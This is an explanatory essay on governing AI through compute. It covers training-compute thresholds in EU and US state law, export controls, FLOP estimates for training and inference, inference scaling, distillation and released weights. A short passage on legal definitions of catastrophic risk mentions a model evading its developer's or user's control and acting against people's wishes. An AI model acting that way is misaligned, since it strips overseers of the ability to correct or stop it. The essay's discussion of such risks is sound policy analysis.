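# Low-compute routes to dangerous AI capability and the limits of governing large training clusters

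## How chip governance aims at large training runs

Chip governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence through the hardware it needs. Much of the literature calls it compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. Governments have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and attached legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. They have also considered having chipmakers build controls into the chips. Most of these measures target large training runs, in which a developer trains a leading model from scratch over weeks or months on thousands of linked chips (a cluster).

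Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Legal thresholds on training apply to the total FLOP over a whole run. This total is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

### Why compute, and why the largest clusters

A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developers set these numbers mostly in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge dataset. Pretraining requires data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is much easier for regulators to control than the other two. Anyone can copy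 a dataset, a published method or a file of weights at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that cannot work for two users at once, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it.

The largest clusters are also hard to hide because of their size. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s (the Nvidia data-centre chip usually used as a yardstick) draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The building that houses such a cluster can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a large power supply. Few companies are involved. A single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market in which most developers rent them.

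Limiting large training runs would matter little if small ones produced the same models. The evidence that they do not comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error at predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute increase. Developers have acted on this pattern by training with more compute. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 into the 2020s, while the price of a given amount of computing halved only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from paying for bigger clusters.

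Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, though. Scaling laws predict a model's average error, but a particular skill can appear suddenly or lag behind. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the use of compute in regulation but still call it a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm". They want regulators to use a compute threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They prefer it to the alternatives because developers can estimate compute before training starts and cloud providers can check it from outside, neither of which is possible with a capability test.

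### What training, fine-tuning, distillation and inference consume

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic. To process one token (a word or piece of a word), a model multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. To learn from that token as well, the training software has to work backwards through the network and calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and that takes about four more. So:

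- training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP;
- inference, meaning the running of a trained model, takes about 2 × active parameters FLOP per token.

"Active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The training rule also uses the active parameter count for these models. Both rules leave out the extra computation needed for very long texts and are accurate at best to within some tens of per cent, which is good enough for comparing quantities that differ by factors of a thousand.

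Several American laws set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching it in ninety days would take roughly 32,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at full use, but chips in real training runs lose much of that waiting for data or for one another. At an assumed 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, one chip performs 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds). At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues use, the 32,000 chips would need about 41 megawatts, again before cooling.

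Everything else people do with models takes less compute, often far less. Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and learns from its scores. Reinforcement learning therefore uses compute for inference as well as training. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. It takes compute for the teacher's inference and the student's training, but doesn't require repeating the teacher's pretraining. The jobs below are invented for illustration, and the last column uses the same 40%.

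| Work | Rule | Example | FLOP | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × active parameters × tokens | 1 trillion active parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 10^26 | 2.9 million chip-days |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × active parameters × tokens | The same model, 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | 170 chip-days |
| Distillation | (2 × teacher's + 6 × student's active parameters) × tokens | The same model writes 1 billion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^21 | 63 chip-days |
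| Inference | 2 × active parameters × tokens | The same model writes a 1,000-token answer | 2 × 10^15 | 5 chip-seconds |

The chip times are minimums, because a trillion-parameter model does not fit on one H100 and a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Fine-tuning can also take more compute than this. According to Heim and Koessler, developers fine-tuning their own general-purpose models usually used about 1% of the pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of in 2024. Starting with someone else's weights therefore reduces the compute needed by between one and four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), depending on how much the new owner wants to change the model.

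Inference takes negligible compute for one answer, as the table shows, but it adds up over many. Setting the two rules equal cancels the parameter count and shows that a model's total inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the example model, that is about 50 trillion tokens, which is a lot for one user but not for a popular service. This is why most of the world's AI compute already went to inference when Sastry and colleagues wrote, even though they estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

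### The rules so far

The European Union's threshold is the lowest now in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Pistillo and Villalobos, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). That is about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. At the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold, and none was known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

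The United States set its own compute threshold in an October 2023 executive order. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners had to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at full speed. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, but some states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York rewrote its own law in March 2026 to match California's, effective January 1, 2027, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)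 describes. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template, though it added a mandatory outside audit.

California, New York and the EU all count compute from later fine-tuning along with the original training run, and the two state laws also name reinforcement learning. New York's first version, signed in December 2025, also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March rewrite removed that clause. None of the thresholds in these laws count inference compute, and whether they should is still disputed.

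Even when models are trained from scratch, the compute thresholds leave a good deal uncovered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and considers the model near the state of the art in August 2025. That is about a third of the European threshold and less than a thirtieth of the American one. The draft treaty would therefore ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Other proposed agreements would set the limit as high as 10^27, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

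Export controls restrict access to chips rather than models. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most useful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to Chinese organisations. It revised the rules a year later. The controls cover data-centre chips but exempt most consumer hardware, such as gaming cards. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 also covers data centres in other countries that rent out significant compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). Unlike a training threshold, export controls limit inference as well as training, because a chip shortage affects both.

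Controls inside the chip are mostly proposals. One would limit how many other chips a chip can exchange data with at high speed, which would leave small groups usable but make large clusters impractical. Others would add a meter that counts operations, or a usage allowance that runs down and must be renewed under licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says on-chip metering still needs research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Cloud providers' billing records, which show who used how many chips and for how long, are the closest thing to a working meter today.

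### What counts as a dangerous capability

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's legislators first defined "dangerous capabilities" and later merged that definition into "catastrophic risk". The enacted text lists three ways a frontier model might contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition.

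Official evaluations group their tests into similar categories, usually biological, cyber and autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, examines models before release by agreement with their developers. Biological tests measure how much more someone can do with the model than with ordinary sources. California's law draws the same distinction by excluding information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. In cyber tests, the model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software or work its way through a network. Autonomy tests measure how far it can pursue a long task without human involvement or against people's wishes.

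A dangerous capability is the ability to make a material difference to harm on this scale. Whether a model has one depends on how someone runs it, including whether its safeguards are on and how much running time the user will pay for. A model's capabilities in this sense can therefore change after training ends, even though its training compute is fixed.

### The assumption, and three things a rule might constrain

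In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari describes compute governance today as "a governance of training". Rules that target training protect the public only to the extent that people without a large cluster also lack dangerous capability.

Few advocates of compute governance would say without qualification that only large training runs can produce dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues list small models with narrow but dangerous skills among the limits of their approach. They still advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, largely to protect privacy, and to address its risks by other means. The 2023 executive order set a second threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, evidently because the general threshold was thought too high for biology. This second threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, or 32 H100s running for 90 days. California's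 SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might also come to pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation might then be necessary. The rules described here nonetheless reflect the assumption, because they impose almost no requirements below their thresholds.

Whether that is a serious fault depends on what the rules are for, and "limiting dangerous capability" can mean at least three things.

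Chip governance has the most control over who first reaches a dangerous capability: which developer trains the first model that has it, in which country, and under what supervision. If new capabilities arrive with the largest training runs, a regulator who can see those runs has few companies to watch and gets some warning before a model is released.

Compute governance might instead constrain who later obtains the capability. A company that repeats the training run is still limited by compute. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. But a company can also download the weights if the developer has published them (an open-weight model), steal them if it has not, or distil the model by training another one on its answers. None of these requires a frontier-scale cluster. *A Multi-Tiered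 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing laws and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what developers must do as capability rises, but hardly address who else may have it afterwards.

The third possibility is to limit how widely anyone can use the capability, which also depends on hardware. By the inference rule, the 32,000 chips that trained the example model could generate at most about 6.4 million tokens a second with it, and three dozen chips about 7,000. Someone with three dozen chips therefore has the full capability but can use it only roughly a thousandth as much. Once the weights are public, though, many owners of modest hardware can together use the capability widely without any large cluster.

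How much protection that difference in scale provides depends on the harm. One copy of a model answering one person's questions might be enough to help with a pathogen, and a shortage of chips would hardly prevent that. Breaking into thousands of networks at once, or running a large population of autonomous agents, takes many tokens and therefore many chips. A rule on large clusters could therefore fail completely against the first danger and still help against the second.

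## The view that cheaper routes defeat governance of large training clusters

Some writers think the failure is broader, because training compute has become a poor guide to what people can do with a model, and anyone who wants a dangerous capability will increasingly be able to get it without a large cluster.

### Running a model longer instead of training a bigger one

The most direct version of this argument comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He was writing a few months after OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's own chart showed o1's score on a hard mathematics test rising with the compute spent on each question. Press reports at the time also suggested that leading developers were getting only modest gains from pretraining models much larger than GPT-4,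 OpenAI's 2023 model. Set out as premises and conclusion, Ord's argument is roughly this:

1. A training-compute threshold separates potentially dangerous models from the rest only if training compute roughly determines how capable a model can be.
2. Running a model for longer on a task can substitute for training a bigger model.
3. So a model below the threshold, run for long enough, can perform like one above it.
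4. Users decide how long to run a model, so no fixed amount of training compute separates safe systems from dangerous ones.

As a rough estimate for the second premise, Ord counts each extra order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, which is within the range of 0.5 to 1 that he takes from earlier studies. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, or roughly the 10^27 in his example. At 40% utilisation, a 10^24 FLOP training run needs about 320 H100s for ninety days, and a 10^27 FLOP run needs about 320,000.

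The extra computation is manageable for someone with only a few questions. If the smaller model has 100 billion active parameters, one H100 takes about half a second to produce a 1,000-token answer at the same utilisation, and under an hour and a half to do 10,000 times as much computation. Doing this for a million questions would take nearly 58,000 chip-days. Ord therefore expects the first threat to come from people who scale up inference, perhaps by a factor of 100,000, on a few important tasks.

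The threshold could also count inference compute, but Ord objects that the present rules regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A developer knows how much compute went into training a model, but the compute used to run it depends on each user. Ord also considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. He thinks this might save the approach, but it would make the rules more complex and less clear-cut.

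The argument applies to clusters as well as thresholds. Training works best when the chips are in one place, but developers can spread inference over many sites. In the October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord expects this to weaken export controls, data centre monitoring and rules requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities.

Heavy inference also counts against the pessimistic conclusion, because it makes stolen and open weights less useful to people with few chips. If the best results take 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Someone who steals or downloads the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. The October revision adds an important exception for a person who wants very good answers to a handful of questions, for example about obtaining a chemical or biological weapon.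 That person doesn't need to run the model at scale, and inference scaling gives them more models to choose from.

All this assumes that the extra inference happens after release. In Ord's second scenario, developers use it during training. A strong model can attempt many proofs and programs, and the developer can check them and train the next model on the best ones. The simplest version of this only lets pretraining start growing again. Ord also considers a loop in which each model learns from its predecessor's long reasoning, which might greatly speed up progress.

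Compute thresholds work better when inference is used in training, because the EU's AI Act counts that inference as training compute. Ord worries that a company could still greatly improve an internal model without outsiders knowing, because he reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a developer puts the model on the European market. That reading is open to dispute. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo which finds that the Act also applies to systems a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions.

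Ord's conclusion became milder over the year. In February he wrote that rapid growth in inference after release would "derail" governance through training thresholds. In his October revision he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" such governance, and that regulators need not abandon the thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also gain from longer inference, and will probably remain the most capable.

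### Three gaps in the rules

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, divides the argument into three specific faults. One of them, "threshold decoupling", is Ord's point that a developer can train below the legal threshold, make up the difference with inference and reach frontier capability without the extra duties. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1.

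R1 is weaker evidence than it seems that inference can replace training. o1 also reasons at length, so long reasoning does not explain how R1 caught up with it. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently, which would be a different problem for a fixed compute threshold.

"Evaluation staleness" means that the results of pre-release safety tests can stop being accurate when someone later runs the model with more inference than the developers used in testing. This matters even if a threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler intend, because the closer examination that follows can also miss the danger. "Reasoning opacity" means that auditors often cannot see the reasoning of closed models, and when they can, the written steps may not reflect what produced the answer.

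Caparelli Piochi thinks AI agents make all three worse. One task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and testing a single call will miss what they achieve together. Caparelli Piochi adds that the total inference compute can far exceed the model's training compute. This can be true of a popular service but hardly of one task. Hundreds of calls at 100,000 tokens each come to tens of millions of tokens, while matching the training compute of a large model takes trillions.

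The paper proposes requiring providers to declare the most inference a user can request, test models at that level, and keep logs of reasoning in high-risk uses. The declaration works only where a provider runs the model, so for open weights the paper proposes disclosure in the model's documentation instead. It does not address distillation, which it treats as a separate way around the threshold.

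*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how people can add tools, software and restricted assets such as classified data to a finished model, as well as inference. Once the design of such software is known, others can copy it freely. Goemans and colleagues argue that rules centred on models largely depend on closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones, and that extra inference can narrow that lead. A criminal who would otherwise have to trick a closed model into helping may then use an open one. Goemans and colleagues would still keep the rules on models and add others, for example for cloud providers and agents.

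### An unstable link between compute and risk

Sara Hooker had already objected to compute thresholds on broader grounds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to remain appropriate. She too criticizes thresholds for ignoring inference, but most of her argument does not depend on that point.

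Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed the older BLOOM 176B, despite having only about 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes this progress to cleaner data, better fine-tuning, distillation from larger models and other improvements in method, many of which require little or no extra training compute.

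Parameter counts exaggerate the fall in compute, because training compute also depends on the amount of text, and developers can train a small model on a great deal of it. The comparisons are also between older and newer models, so they show that the compute needed for a given score falls over time, which is enough to make a fixed threshold go out of date. They are not evidence that the largest training run in a given year fails to produce that year's most capable model.

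In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) extends the point from test scores to harm. Puri estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, sexual extortion and voice-cloning fraud using small open models, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. These are serious crimes, but most would fall well short of the mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that the American laws are meant to prevent.

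Hooker also doubts that anyone knows where to set a compute threshold. Particular skills are hard to predict from compute, and neither American nor European policymakers explained why they chose 10^26 or 10^25. The lower American threshold for biological models shows how a threshold can catch harmless models and miss worrying ones. At least one model exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming any more dangerous than earlier ones, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

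Hooker still wants governments to pick out models for scrutiny. She proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover roughly the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index that uses compute as one measure among others.

### More companies at the frontier

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo (2025) asks what would happen to the industry if there were a limit to what pretraining alone could achieve, perhaps because developers ran out of good text. The leaders would stop pulling ahead, and other companies would catch up. The leaders would also need fewer chips for pretraining, so chips would become cheaper and still more companies could reach the limit.

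Regulators would then have to follow many developers instead of a few, all looking for different ways around the same limit. Export controls would also be less effective, because chips would be easier to get and would matter less.

Caputo presents this as one possible future. The existing rules would still work if AI progress stalled, because there would be little new to govern. They would also work if a breakthrough made larger pretraining runs worthwhile again. Alternatively, inference chips might become the scarce resource and let the biggest companies keep their advantage. Compute would then remain a useful target for regulation, but the rules would have to cover inference as well as training.

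### Released weights cannot be recalled

The argument from irreversibility concerns what anyone can do after people obtain a capability, whereas the arguments so far concern how they obtain it. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards, connect the model to other tools and pass it on without the developer knowing.

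Taking down the original download may not make a model unavailable, because other people may have kept or reposted copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there is no way to roll back all the copies of a published model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also calls open release irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this as a reason to choose the release channel carefully, and describes staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and monitors each step.

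A further claim is that a single release undoes any later control of clusters. If a developer or a thief publishes weights with a dangerous capability, no restriction on future training runs will remove that capability. Ansari reports a related argument by Alexander that highly capable open-weight models make governance through compute chokepoints partly obsolete, because their users don't all depend on a few cloud providers.

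Governments can't take back a capability that has already been released, but they could still prevent or delay the training of a stronger model, and a shortage of chips could still limit how widely people use the old one. Because a release is irreversible, a rule has to work before the first release, everywhere that someone might release the capability.

This argument is also in some tension with Ord's. The more a capability depends on long inference, the less useful the weights are to someone with few chips. The two arguments are most compatible for a person with a few questions and plenty of time, such as someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon.

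### Which premises could fail

The premise that nobody can recall a published file is close to a fact about how computers work. The other main premises are empirical, and each could be false or only partly true.

Ord's argument depends on inference replacing training for dangerous tasks in particular. Ord says inference helps most where someone can check an answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. A suspected software flaw can often be checked this way, but a plan for laboratory work is harder to check because doing so may require an experiment that takes weeks.

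Ord's argument also depends on the gains from inference continuing far enough. He acknowledges that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, although he expected developers to keep pushing the plateaus back. If inference could never add more than the equivalent of, say, a hundredfold increase in training compute, regulators could keep a fixed threshold by lowering it by a factor of a hundred. They would have to cover many more models, but the threshold would still serve its purpose. Ord's conclusion that no such threshold exists holds only if the gains are either very large or too unpredictable to allow for.

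Caputo's crowded frontier depends on larger pretraining runs no longer producing worthwhile gains, which was unsettled when he and Ord wrote in early 2025. Hooker's critique can hold even if larger runs keep producing such gains, but only if the compute required for a dangerous capability keeps falling, and falls too irregularly for regulators to adjust the threshold in time.

Finally, the argument from irreversibility assumes that someone will release or lose weights good enough to be dangerous. Whether that happens depends partly on who trains such models. If they come only from large training runs, then until the weights get out, a government that controls those runs can also control which models people using low-compute routes can start from.

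## The view that control of large clusters still sets the pace

Defenders of governing large clusters accept that low-compute routes exist, but argue that every one of them starts from a model that someone trained with a lot of compute. On this view, a government that oversees the largest training runs can see a dangerous capability coming and has some influence over when it first appears. People with less compute get the capability later, and everyone else can use the interval to prepare.

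Control of large clusters sets the pace only if the largest training runs keep producing the most capable models. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind staff, describes several ways training compute has become a worse guide to capability. Reasoning training, for example, probably added less than 10% to the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but together with longer inference it raised the score on a hard science test from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to arise where developers spend the most compute. Reasoning training needs a strong pretrained model, and the leading developers can use it too.

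In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, but they doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. Their prediction has held up fairly well so far. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates the gain from reasoning at about tenfold on some tests and finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget.

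### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why leading developers need not lose their lead to smaller ones as training gets cheaper every year. In their model, hardware (*f*ₕ) determines how many operations a developer gets for the money it spends on training (*i*), and algorithms (*f*ₐ) determine the performance (*p*) those operations produce, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

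Each improvement has two effects:

- The **access effect** is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
- The **performance effect** is that a given budget buys more performance, so those already ahead get further.

The terms come from Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, who applied them to training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Pilz and colleagues illustrate them with a big spender, a mid-sized company and an individual, all waiting for algorithms and chips to improve enough for some "Capability X". The big spender gets it first, then the company, then the individual, and by then the big spender has something better.

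*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better software reduces the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. It places about 200 models on a single capability scale, using results from around 40 benchmarks, and separates the progress due to software from the progress due to more training compute. The table applies that rate to a capability that first needs 10^26 FLOP, with the same assumptions about chips as before.

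| Years later | FLOP needed for the same capability | H100s needed for 90 days | What 32,000 H100s can do in 90 days, in FLOP at the original efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

After three years, someone with 150 H100s can match the original model. By then, the owner of the original cluster can train a model that would have taken over 200 times as much compute at the start.

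The same rate gives a rough estimate of how long a follower has to wait. With a tenth of the leader's compute and the same algorithms, the wait is log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months. With a hundredth, it is about 31 months. Faster software progress shortens the wait but leaves the ratio between leader and follower unchanged. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait 25 months instead of 15. So rapid progress can preserve the leaders' advantage while giving the rest of society less time to prepare.

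These figures are only as reliable as the benchmarks behind them, and Ho and colleagues warn that developers can optimise models for particular tests. A single number for capability also hides differences between tasks. The compute a model needs to help someone build a pathogen could fall much faster or more slowly than the average.

Budgets and algorithms also differ more between developers than the simple model assumes. Leading companies have raised their spending quickly, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, and they now publish less about their methods. Both changes lengthen the time others need to catch up, though published or stolen weights can cut it to almost nothing.

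A performance ceiling also helps followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving the leaders little room to improve. A dangerous skill could have a similar ceiling. If a model is already good enough to help with a particular attack, the existence of a better one does little to reduce the danger. Pilz and colleagues also concede that some dangerous capabilities may never need a large run. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

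### Thresholds as a first filter

Advocates can accept all this and still want a threshold, depending on its purpose. Because compute is only a crude guide to risk, Heim and Koessler want a threshold to trigger notification, testing and some precautions, with the test results determining which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt. A developer could drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The EU's AI Act partly works this way, since a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk.

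They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The threshold is an easy way to decide which platforms to examine and isn't meant to mark the point where a platform becomes dangerous.

This is a decent answer to Hooker's complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm results in some testing and paperwork. It's a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous ones, since nobody has to examine a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and leave them partly to other rules.

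They would also count only pretraining compute, unlike current laws. Scaling laws describe pretraining compute, fine-tuning usually adds little to the total, and many companies may fine-tune the same model, so measuring and reporting every version would take a lot of work. They would instead allow for later improvements when setting the threshold, perhaps by making it ten times lower.

Updating the threshold is a harder problem. If it follows the frontier, it rises as the largest runs grow and continues to cover a few rich companies, but if it follows a fixed capability, it has to fall. At the rate in the table, 10^26 would become 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, and the rule would cover anyone able to rent 150 H100s for about three months. Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma and add that the threshold might not need to fall so quickly if society gets better at coping with models of a given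 capability.

### Time to prepare defences

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people a "critical period". The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Controls on large clusters suit policies aimed at the frontier. They become less effective each year at restricting a fixed capability, as nuclear controls would if a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with enough soil. Toner doesn't advocate trying to keep dangerous models scarce permanently, but she thinks a delay is worth having. Governments could use it to screen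 orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. They could also lengthen the delay by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that adaptation becomes more important as the number of developers of advanced AI grows and controlling them gets harder. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

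Defenders can also use the leading model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws took longer than finding them, so a longer lead helps defenders only if somebody does this work.

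The warning was justified. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model performed about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that a shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back. According to the paper, they have stayed close to their American rivals by smuggling chips, renting restricted chips in other countries and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the United States closed these routes, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the technology. Fewer chips would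 also hamper distillation, because training the student model still takes compute.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this because it competes with the Chinese companies, and its proposals would restrict their chips, cut off their access to its models and promote American AI abroad. The 12-to-24-month lead is a projection that depends on enforcement working. Anthropic estimated that American models were only "at least several months" ahead when it wrote.

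The projection is plausible on simple assumptions, though. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the largest training runs differed by the same factor and both sides had the same algorithms, Ho's rate would give a lead of about 16 months. Distillation and smuggling could explain why the actual lead is shorter, but so could good Chinese research or a smaller gap in the compute used for the best models.

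Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a developer with ten times less compute than a rival probably can't fully make up the difference. Better ideas are unlikely to close the gap, because finding and testing them also takes compute. Each side can copy the other, and even a developer that understood a rival's method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Distillation helps more, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is thin and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change its conclusion.

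In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025 despite the export controls, because a country with fewer chips can still concentrate enough of them on one flagship training run. He thought the controls would instead limit how many experiments China could run and how many copies of a model it could deploy. That is a good reason to restrict chips, but it supports limiting the scale of use more than it supports the claim that controls can determine who gets a capability first.

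### Whether a few months are enough

One objection is that a dangerous capability does damage even when the developer that reaches it isn't the first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Keeping capabilities scarce for longer would require much more intrusive rules, such as licences for releasing models and limits on open weights, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat those rules. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience instead.

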